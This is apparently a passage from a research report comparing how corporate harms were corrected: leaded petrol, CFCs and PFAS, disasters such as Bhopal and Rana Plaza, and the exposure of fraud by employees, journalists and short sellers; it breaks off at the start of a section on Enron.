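Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half. Catalytic converters alone could account for a drop of that size. Suppose drivers replaced a tenth of the country's cars each year from 1975, and every new car needed unleaded petrol. The share of cars using leaded petrol would then have fallen from 80% at the end of 1976 to 40% at the end of 1980.

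Germany's experience suggests that health evidence could also achieve a lot by itself. Because of health concerns, Germany cut the lead in its petrol by about three quarters, from about 0.6 to 0.15 grams per litre, in two steps in 1972 and 1976, long before converters were common there. It introduced unleaded petrol only in 1984, when it wanted converters to reduce the pollution that was killing its forests.

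In his best-known study, published in 1979, Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQ scores, by about five points on average. The industry called this difference small, but if a whole population's average falls from 100 to 95, with the usual spread of scores, the share below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%. The study came too late to have caused the first American cuts to lead in petrol. Research like his had more influence in 1985, when the EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol by about 90%, mainly on health grounds.

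By then regulators also had blood tests showing that the cuts were working. Average blood lead in Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The average for children fell from 13.7 µg/dl in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Some of that decline came from removing lead from food cans and paint.

The United States completed its phase-out of leaded petrol for cars in 1995. Other countries took longer, and some sellers worked to keep selling there. In 2010 Innospec, formerly the British manufacturer Octel, pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying the lead additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

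### CFCs

Midgley later invented CFCs too, as a safe gas for refrigerators. They are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that the chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

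DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to Montague, an environmental newsletter writer. The company promised to stop making them if the science showed that they were harming the ozone layer. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, quotes a July 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale". The United States nevertheless banned most CFC aerosols by 1978, before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. Manufacturers could switch to cheap propellants or pump sprays, and many customers had already stopped buying aerosols.

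Refrigerators, foams and solvents were harder to change. European governments settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979. According to Greenpeace, DuPont set up an industry lobby group in 1980 and suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the company argued that further regulation should wait for more research. DuPont later defended that position in a statement citing measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years and models that predicted no significant change for decades.

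In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40%, which the models had not predicted. The following year DuPont supported worldwide limits on CFCs. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998.

The ozone hole's role in bringing about the treaty is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks left the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole could still have influenced the politicians and companies behind the negotiators. According to *Protecting the ozone*, a journal article, arguments over the treaty stopped abruptly in the winter of 1987–88, when scientists reached their conclusions about the hole.

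The evidence had a clearer effect on DuPont. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Nine days later the company said it would stop making CFCs.

The decision may also have been profitable. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, reported that CFC prices rose 30% within a month of the first treaty limits taking effect in July 1989, while production costs stayed the same. It estimated a windfall of $2 billion or more in the first two years for DuPont and Allied-Signal, the two largest producers. DuPont could then sell its customers the replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits the industry's change from opposition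 to support with helping the treaty succeed.

In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". He hoped that nobody would die or suffer harm, but the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over 50 years, because CFCs already in the air will keep destroying ozone for decades. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

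### PFAS

3M and DuPont made most of the older PFAS. The best-studied are PFOS, which 3M used in Scotchgard, and PFOA, or C8, which DuPont used to make Teflon. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents with the published research. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and she advised handling them "with extreme care". According to a 1970 memo from DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia, the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".

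Judged on comparable evidence, the companies probably knew this 10 to 20 years before the public health community. Journals published a growing number of animal studies showing liver damage from the 1980s onwards. Gaber and colleagues put the gap at 40 years, which is too high because they compare findings in animals with the confirmation of disease in humans in 2011.

DuPont also had evidence from its workers. In 1978 its doctor found borderline liver results in 60% of 31 employees. A later comparison found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in exposed workers as in others. The company then had two laboratories repeat the tests and adopted the wider of their two normal ranges. A survey of eight pregnancies among exposed workers found two babies with eye defects. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect of any kind, so two or more would occur by chance in only about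 one in 45 groups of eight. DuPont moved women out of the exposed areas but told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

Kehoe had published industry-funded reassurances for decades. The 39 PFAS documents mostly show companies keeping quiet, and Gaber and colleagues found no clear evidence in them of a programme to fund favourable studies. But the sample is small, and it was collected by a lawyer suing DuPont.

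#### From a farmer's cattle to the C8 Science Panel

The lawyer, Robert Bilott, had defended chemical companies before he sued DuPont in the late 1990s on behalf of Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying beside a company landfill. Discovery, which had also exposed the tobacco companies' internal files, gave Bilott DuPont's internal research, and the company settled in 2001. That March, he sent the EPA and other regulators a 972-page submission based on the documents.

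The EPA had been able to demand much of this information since the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 it accused DuPont of breaking that law. DuPont settled, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.2 million on environmental projects. The civil penalty was the largest the agency had obtained under an environmental law, and equaled about six days of DuPont's revenue from PFOA.

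Bilott's second case, for people whose drinking water contained PFOA, produced better evidence. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for a study of the community and to let the C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists chosen jointly by both sides, decide which diseases PFOA probably caused. It also agreed not to dispute those links in later lawsuits. About 69,000 people gave medical histories, and nearly all gave blood, in return for $400 each. Their typical PFOA level was roughly seven times the national one, and individual levels varied enough for the panel to compare people with very different exposures.

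In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to birth defects. The eight pregnancies had been a good reason to investigate further, but they did not prove a link. DuPont and its successor Chemours eventually paid $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, an average of about $190,000 each.

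3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and did so by 2002. American manufacturers eliminated PFOA by the end of 2015 under a voluntary agreement with the EPA. Between 1999 and 2018, average blood levels fell by more than 85% for PFOS and 70% for PFOA, according to the CDC. But more than 12,000 PFAS variants exist, and the chemicals already in drinking water break down extremely slowly.

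#### Drinking-water limits

Until 2024 the United States had no enforceable federal limit on PFAS in drinking water. In 2000 a West Virginia utility that found C8 in its water could only tell customers that DuPont considered its own guideline safe. In April 2024 the EPA set limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS and 10 for three others, including GenX, DuPont's replacement for PFOA. Utilities have until April 2029 to comply.

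The rule also limits mixtures of four PFAS. A utility divides each chemical's concentration by its health threshold, and the sum of the results must not exceed 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 5 of GenX would exceed the mixture limit, at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, even though each chemical is below its own limit.

On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed to drop its drinking-water limits for all PFAS except PFOA and PFOS, and to let utilities apply for two more years to meet those two limits. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026) reports that the agency presents dropping the limits as correcting an unlawful procedure. Critics say dropping them may breach a law against weakening drinking-water standards, according to LaMotte (2026) in *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration*. Despite the word "removed" in that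 headline, Jones (2026) confirms in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that neither proposal was final as of 21 November 2026.

Industry groups and water utilities are also challenging the 2024 rule in court. In January the judges refused the EPA's request to strike down the disputed limits without a full hearing, and they heard arguments on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

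Other federal action has been mixed. In August 2026 the same court upheld a rule that lets the EPA order polluters to clean up PFOA and PFOS, and National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* reports that industry groups did not appeal. But in PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026), two former EPA officials say the administration held up a study of which industries discharge the chemicals. Without the study, regulators may again depend on companies to disclose their discharges.

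### The four dates, and why CFCs were faster

| | Leaded petrol, US | CFCs, worldwide | PFOA, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal knowledge | 1922 | 1974 | 1970 |
| First public evidence | 1926 | 1974 | 1980s |
| Forcing event | 1970 | 1985 | 2001 |
| Effective remedy | 1980 | 1989 | 2015 |
| Correction lag | 58 years | 15 years | 45 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. The 1926 evidence showed that people had lead in their bodies, not that it had made them ill. For CFCs, 1989 is when the treaty limits took effect, but production didn't fall by half until roughly four years later. PFOA levels in blood were falling before 2015, but many people will keep drinking it until at least 2029.

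A handful of companies dominated all three markets, so having few producers cannot explain why the harm from CFCs was corrected faster. The availability of substitutes does not explain it well either. Midgley himself demonstrated a petrol and alcohol blend in 1921, although he thought alcohol too expensive, and the Montreal treaty came before replacements for many uses of CFCs were on sale.

Commercial advantage explains more, because DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs but had less reason to replace lead. One of its employees told Needleman that the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million developing another additive. But commercial advantage cannot explain the aerosol ban, which DuPont did not want. Visible evidence cannot explain it either, because the ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

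When each problem began also matters. In 1925 the Public Health Service could hold a conference but had little power to regulate petrol. Once the Clean Air Act gave the EPA that power, lead use fell substantially within ten years, faster than CFCs were corrected. PFOA took 45 years from almost the same starting point, so a regulator with legal power was not enough. The EPA lacked the evidence, and outsiders did not know to look for a chemical whose effects DuPont had kept quiet. Until at least 1990, researchers could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace it through the body.

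CFC researchers had public funding and could measure ozone without a company's permission. Patterson could also measure lead without permission, but only 40 years after leaded gasoline went on sale. Industry-funded research could be independent too. DuPont paid for the C8 Science Panel as well as its own laboratory, but it could not choose the panel's members alone, change the panel's conclusions or keep them secret.

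## Do industrial disasters force correction?

Disasters have forced some of the fastest corrections, but usually where someone had already drafted the remedy. A factory collapse makes it obvious where to look, which outsiders did not know with PFOA. The United States rewrote its drug law within nine months of a mass poisoning in 1937, and clothing brands began signing a binding safety agreement 19 days after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. Yet in Brazil, a mining dam collapsed in 2019, a little over three years after a similar one, and the company Vale was involved in both.

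### Why sudden deaths get attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a known or neglected problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Change becomes possible when all three meet, which he called a policy window.

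Statistics can put a problem in the first stream, but Kingdon thought problems usually need "a little push" before people in government notice them. Smoking kills about 1,300 Americans on an average day, more than died at Rana Plaza, but no single day's deaths make the news.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his criteria. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals a possible future harm, the harm is concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. An accident caused by an AI system could meet these criteria as easily as a mine explosion could. The last criterion probably matters a great deal for corporate harms, because a firm that learns of a danger first can prepare its defence, as the tobacco and asbestos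 companies did.

The line between events and statistics is not sharp. DeLeo and colleagues point out that swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 spread so quickly that the case counts had much the same effect as a sudden disaster.

Birkland calls industrial disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change anything. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) contrasts two American accidents. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already far apart.

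Attention also fades quickly. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most policy windows close before anyone can use them, so a solution may have to be ready before the disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland lists conditions for turning awareness into policy, including media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, organized advocacy groups and existing policy ideas. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after a disaster some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it.

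### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely in tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. No law required toxicity tests, and the company tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

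The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The American Medical Association received the first reports on 11 October. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles. With local officials, they recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons made. The roughly six gallons they did not recover caused all the deaths. At the same rate, the full supply would have killed about 4,300 people.

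The FDA could seize the drug only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

A small group of officials and lawyers had started drafting a replacement for this law in March 1933, more than four years before the disaster, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced it that June. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but the bill was stuck in Congress. In response to the disaster, Congress added a section requiring companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them. President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports of deaths.

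The FDA's own history credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through. But Cavers, who had helped draft the bill, complained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, soon after it passed, that the press had largely ignored it. He could find only one front-page mention in the *New York Times* in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries, and he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew there was a new law. The two accounts are compatible if the deaths, which newspapers and radio did publicize, mainly frightened legislators.

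Earlier drug deaths had not forced a correction. In 1937 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminded the public that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years, and that cinchophen, a treatment for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. Those deaths had come a few at a time, in different places.

### Bhopal and the right to know

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas, mostly methyl isocyanate. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher.

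Management had plenty of warning. A leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a worker in December 1981. In May 1982 a safety team from the American parent company inspected the plant and reported a potential for serious toxic releases. That autumn Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, began publishing articles predicting a catastrophe. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration was off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

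Bhopal became a domestic concern for Americans because Union Carbide also made the chemical that leaked there at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the Institute plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. Congress was already revising its law on cleaning up toxic waste, and campaigners had spent years winning "right-to-know" laws in cities and states, including New Jersey in 1983. The campaigners therefore had a proposal and a bill to attach it to. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law on 17 October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal.

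The Act required local emergency plans and created the Toxics Release Inventory, but it did not require factories to reduce their releases. Manufacturing plants that exceed a reporting threshold for a listed chemical must send the EPA annual figures on what they release, which the EPA then publishes.

#### What disclosure did

In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) tested whether investors and journalists learned anything new from the inventory's first figures, published in June 1989. He used an event study, which compares a share's actual return on a given day with the return predicted from its usual relationship to the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of publication. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with high pollution figures.

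The losses show that investors had underestimated something, perhaps future clean-up costs, but not that companies polluted less as a result. But Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the firms whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors do not react consistently, however. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that they penalized chemical companies for increases in emissions without rewarding decreases, while they rewarded electric utilities for decreases without penalizing increases.

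According to the EPA, reported releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years. It is unclear how much of this decline disclosure caused, a question that *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* investigated using data from oil refineries. No national record existed before the inventory, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling. Plants estimate many of the figures they report, and equipment installed to meet other pollution rules may also remove toxic chemicals. Even if disclosure caused only a quarter of the decline, it would have cut reported releases by about 11%, a good result for a reporting requirement.

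### Rana Plaza and the Accord

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. Its owner had added floors without proper permission. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared and an engineer called the building unsafe. A bank and the shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next day, but factory managers ordered their employees back to work. The building collapsed that morning and killed 1,134 people.

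Western brands had known for years that Bangladeshi factories were dangerous. The collapse of the Spectrum factory in 2005 killed 64 people, and a fire at Tazreen Fashions in November 2012 killed at least 112. At a 2011 meeting in Dhaka, a Walmart representative said it was not financially feasible for brands to pay for the electrical and fire safety improvements the factories needed, according to minutes that Bloomberg reported after the Tazreen fire.

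Unions and labour groups had already drafted a binding agreement on fire and building safety that would take effect once four brands had joined. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed that September. No other company signed, even after the Tazreen fire. On 13 May 2013, 19 days after the Rana Plaza collapse, H&M, Inditex and several other large companies agreed to join an expanded version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually signed.

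Unlike earlier voluntary audits, the Accord let unions take a brand to binding arbitration. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings, and brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. A supplier that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the Accord. In January 2018 one brand settled an arbitration for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. By that spring, the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

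Those figures come from the Accord itself and measure repairs rather than lives saved. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare changes among garment workers with changes among workers in other industries. Garment workers' conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to roughly the 79th. Their wages rose by roughly 10%.

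The wage result is probably due more to the government than to the brands, because Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77% at the end of 2013. The comparison also cannot separate the Accord's effects from those of other responses to the collapse, such as a parallel scheme set up by Walmart, Gap and other American retailers.

Laura Boudreau ran a randomized trial to test the effect of enforcing a single safety rule. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. Working with the American retailers' scheme, she randomly chose which of 84 factories would face enforcement first. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no significant drop in wages, employment or productivity. The gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. The study provides little evidence about the bigger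 structural repairs, which had mostly happened by then, but it suggests that some safety rules cost less than factory owners feared.

### When nothing changes, or the change fades

Mining disasters have long led to American safety laws. After an explosion killed 12 men at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006, Congress passed a new law within six months. On 5 April 2010, another explosion killed 29 at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in the same state. Federal inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009. That December, the House of Representatives voted 214 to 193 for a mine safety bill, but the fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority, and Congress never passed it.

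The bill failed even though there was an organized union, so having a proposal ready is not enough to force correction. Republicans had just won control of the next House and the coal industry opposed the bill, so what Kingdon calls the politics stream was missing.

Upper Big Branch did lead to one change in the law. A section of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law, passed in July 2010, required listed mining companies to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the regulator already published the same records online. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines and found that the requirement cut citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, but also lowered labour productivity by about 0.9%. The information apparently had more effect once investors saw it in a company's own financial reports.

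Fifteen days after Upper Big Branch, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Regulators tightened some requirements within months but took until April 2016 to finish their main rule on well control, which covers the equipment and procedures for preventing a blowout. They loosened the rule in May 2019, under a new administration, and reversed some of those changes in 2023. An agency rule is easier to adopt after a disaster than a statute, but it is easier for a later government to undo.

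#### Fundão and Brumadinho

Mines store their waste, known as tailings, behind dams. An upstream dam is the cheapest kind, because each new level rests partly on the waste already there. If saturated waste is disturbed, it can suddenly behave like a liquid, and the dam collapses with little warning.

The Fundão dam in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais collapsed on 5 November 2015. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture between the mining companies Vale and BHP. The mud killed 19 people and flowed down the Doce river to the Atlantic. An engineer had warned Samarco about cracks the year before. In 2016 a panel of experts hired by the companies published a detailed explanation of how the dam had liquefied.

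Campaigners put a dam safety bill titled "Sea of Mud Never Again" before the state legislature in 2016. A committee voted down a strict version in July 2018. Vale had its own slogan, "Mariana never again", which referred to the municipality where the Fundão dam stood.

On 25 January 2019 an upstream dam at Vale's mine near Brumadinho, in the same state, collapsed and killed 270 people. Many were Vale workers eating lunch in a canteen directly below the dam. Reuters reported the next month that an internal Vale document from October 2018 had put the dam's risk of failure at twice the maximum the company tolerated. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable in 2018.

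This time the state passed the bill within about a month, and the national regulator banned upstream dams. The deadlines for removing existing ones have slipped. By the end of 2024 Vale had eliminated 17 of its 30 upstream structures, and it plans to finish in 2035.

### The four dates

| | Bhopal plant | Bangladeshi garment factories | Vale's upstream dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal knowledge | 1982 | 2005 | 2015 |
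| First public evidence | 1982 | 2005 | 2015 |
| Forcing event | 1984 | 2013 | 2019 |
| Effective remedy | 1984 | 2018 | 2024 |
| Correction lag | 2 years | 13 years | 9 years |

This report treats the plant's closure as the remedy for Bhopal, although it came too late to prevent the disaster. Union Carbide's safety team and the journalist Rajkumar Keswani both gave warnings in 1982, so the report counts the period of secrecy as zero. The dates for Bangladesh refer to the brands and to unsafe factories in general. The managers at Rana Plaza itself had a specific warning one day before the collapse.

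Vale may have known about the danger before 2015, which would mean it took longer to correct it. Dating the remedy to 2024 also understates the delay, because 13 of the structures were still there.

These lags are much shorter than those for tobacco, asbestos or lead. The repair stage after the forcing event took five years or less in all three cases, compared with at least 26 years for smoking. But the contest stage lasted until people died, and in Bangladesh and Brazil an earlier fatal accident had not ended it.

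### Do disasters teach?

DeLeo and colleagues cite evidence that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities tend to arise as experience accumulates. That fits Brazil, where the bill failed after one dam collapse and passed after a second, and Bangladesh, where brands had already seen the Spectrum and Tazreen factory disasters. DeLeo and colleagues also caution that passing a law doesn't prove learning, since many new laws only send more money to existing programmes.

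Companies seem to learn from accidents, but they may also forget. Peter Madsen's 2009 study of American coal mines found that mines learned from disasters and minor accidents, including those at other companies. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found a cycle in which drug companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error, then drifted back towards other goals.

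Shareholders also do not punish companies for long enough to reliably force correction. Laguna (2009) studied chemical explosions between 1990 and 2005 and found that heavy news coverage softened the initial fall in the share price, but slightly hurt the price after a few months.

Inquiries can produce the wrong lessons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reorganized much of its emergency management around terrorism, and in 2005 it responded badly to Hurricane Katrina. Birkland warns in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that official investigations can favour simple explanations or protect powerful people, for example by blaming Katrina's deaths on poor residents for choosing to live below sea level.

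Reforms also tend to be closely tailored to the last disaster. The Accord covered garment factories that supplied its members, so it did not apply to the Bangladeshi food and drink factory where a fire killed more than 50 people in July 2021, many of them behind a locked exit. The 1938 law protected Americans from untested solvents, but in 2022 contaminated medicines, including syrups containing diethylene glycol, killed at least 300 children in the Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan.

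Sometimes a reform has little to do with the disaster that prompted it. In 1962 Congress reacted to thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. *New Rules for New Drugs* notes that efficacy had not been an issue with thalidomide. The idea was already in a pending bill, and the disaster got the bill passed.

The Toxics Release Inventory is also the best evidence that a disaster can prompt action on slow harms. It covers routine emissions, which poison people gradually, even though a sudden leak brought it about. Campaigners had wanted those figures before Bhopal. Residents of Bhopal had no comparable success. Chemical waste stayed at the abandoned plant for decades, contaminating groundwater nearby, and the authorities did not remove the last 337 tonnes of stored waste until January 2025.

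## When do short sellers, journalists and employees expose corporate fraud?

Corporate frauds usually come to light within a few years, much sooner than the harms from tobacco, asbestos or lead. False accounting lasted about four years at Enron, an American energy trader, and at least five at Wirecard, a German payments company. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) questioned both companies' accounts well before auditors or financial regulators acted.

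### Who finds fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The figures here come from their October 2009 draft. The *Journal of Finance* published the final article in 2010.

The study started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers tend to sue after any sharp fall in a share price. It kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then excluded several kinds of weak or unsuitable case, including suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled without a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

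For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news articles to find who first prompted the exposure, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. A law student and at least one of the three researchers classified each case separately, and the researchers classified all the cases again a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure.

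Short sellers have good reasons to hide, so the researchers tested for them separately. They credited a short seller with exposing the fraud if short selling in the three months before the exposure was more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level. This rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. It may credit them with too many, since heavy short selling could also mean that investors had noticed a problem that somebody else then exposed.

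The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
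| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

These shares differ somewhat from those in Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), a working paper with the same title that covered 230 cases. In that version, employees accounted for 19%, industry regulators for 16%, the media and auditors for 14% each, and the SEC, which regulates the American stock market, for 6%. The combined share of short sellers and shareholders changed most, from 9% in 2007 to 18% in the later draft.

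Auditors had good access to the accounts but little reason to speak up. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed the fraud. Journalists had more to gain, especially from a scandal at a famous company. Of the 17 journalists with traceable careers, three (18%) had a better job within a year and none had a worse one. Among similar journalists at the same publications, 10% moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one.

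The typical exposed fraud did not last long. The *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”* (Dyck et al., 2010) gives a median of 1.2 years for frauds exposed from outside management. That figure is probably too low, because it counts from the start date alleged in the lawsuit and caps durations at three years. Karpoff's slides for *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2011) report a median of 26 months from the start of the violation to its exposure in SEC enforcement cases. Both medians leave out frauds that are never caught, which are the majority according to a later estimate based on the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

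### How a short sale works

To sell short, an investor borrows shares, usually through a broker, and sells them at the current price. Later she buys the same number of shares and returns them to the lender. If she sells 100,000 borrowed shares at €100 and buys them back at €40, she makes €6 million, minus the lender's fee and other costs.

The prospect of this profit can pay for an investigation. Suppose a fund is considering a €10 million short position. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the company is a fraud whose shares will fall by 80% within two years, and a 40% chance that the shares will rise by 50%. Borrowing the shares costs 3% a year. In millions of euros, the expected profit is:

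(0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 5) − (2 × 0.3) = 2.2

The fund could spend up to €2.2 million on accountants, interviews and site visits and still expect to break even. An ordinary investor who suspects the same fraud can avoid a loss by selling her shares, but she earns nothing from proving it.

Several things limit short selling:

- The lender can raise the fee or ask for the shares back. If borrowing cost 30% a year, the fund in the example would expect to lose €3.2 million.
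- A buyer can lose only what she paid, but a short seller's loss has no limit, because a share price can keep rising. As it rises, the broker demands more collateral. A short seller who cannot supply it has to buy the shares back at a loss, even if the company later turns out to be a fraud.
- Companies sue short sellers or accuse them of crimes. The shares of 266 American companies that publicly fought short sellers in such ways went on to trail the market by about 2% a month over the following year.
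- Governments sometimes ban short sales. In September 2008 the SEC banned them for about 800 financial companies for nearly three weeks.

#### Do short sellers spread false alarms?

Critics say that short sellers invent or exaggerate problems to push prices down. Short sellers do have an incentive to do this, since a false rumour can be profitable even if it lasts only one afternoon. *The Long and Short of It* (Blocher, Engelberg and Reed, 2010) presents evidence that short sellers manipulate prices at the end of the year, presumably because lower prices improve their annual results.

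On average, though, short sellers seem to be well informed. *Which Shorts Are Informed?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2007) studied orders on the New York Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2004. Heavily shorted shares underperformed lightly shorted ones by 1.16% over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk. If short sellers mostly profited from false rumours, we would expect prices to recover as the rumours collapsed. But few short sales come with a public accusation of fraud, so the result is weak evidence of how often such accusations are true.

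*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) provides more direct evidence, from actual misconduct. It found that short selling in companies with false accounts rose steadily over the 19 months before exposure, particularly when the misconduct was severe. Where there was more short selling, the misconduct was discovered sooner and the share price was less inflated until then, so people who bought shares during the fraud overpaid by less. Discovery may have been faster partly because short sellers chose frauds that were already close to collapse.

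### Enron

Enron traded long-term contracts for gas and electricity. It used mark-to-market accounting, which let it record the profit it expected from a contract as soon as it signed. If a 20-year contract seemed likely to earn $5 million a year, Enron could report a large part of the $100 million total immediately, using its own forecasts where no market price existed. To keep its profits growing, it had to sign bigger contracts the next year or make more optimistic forecasts.

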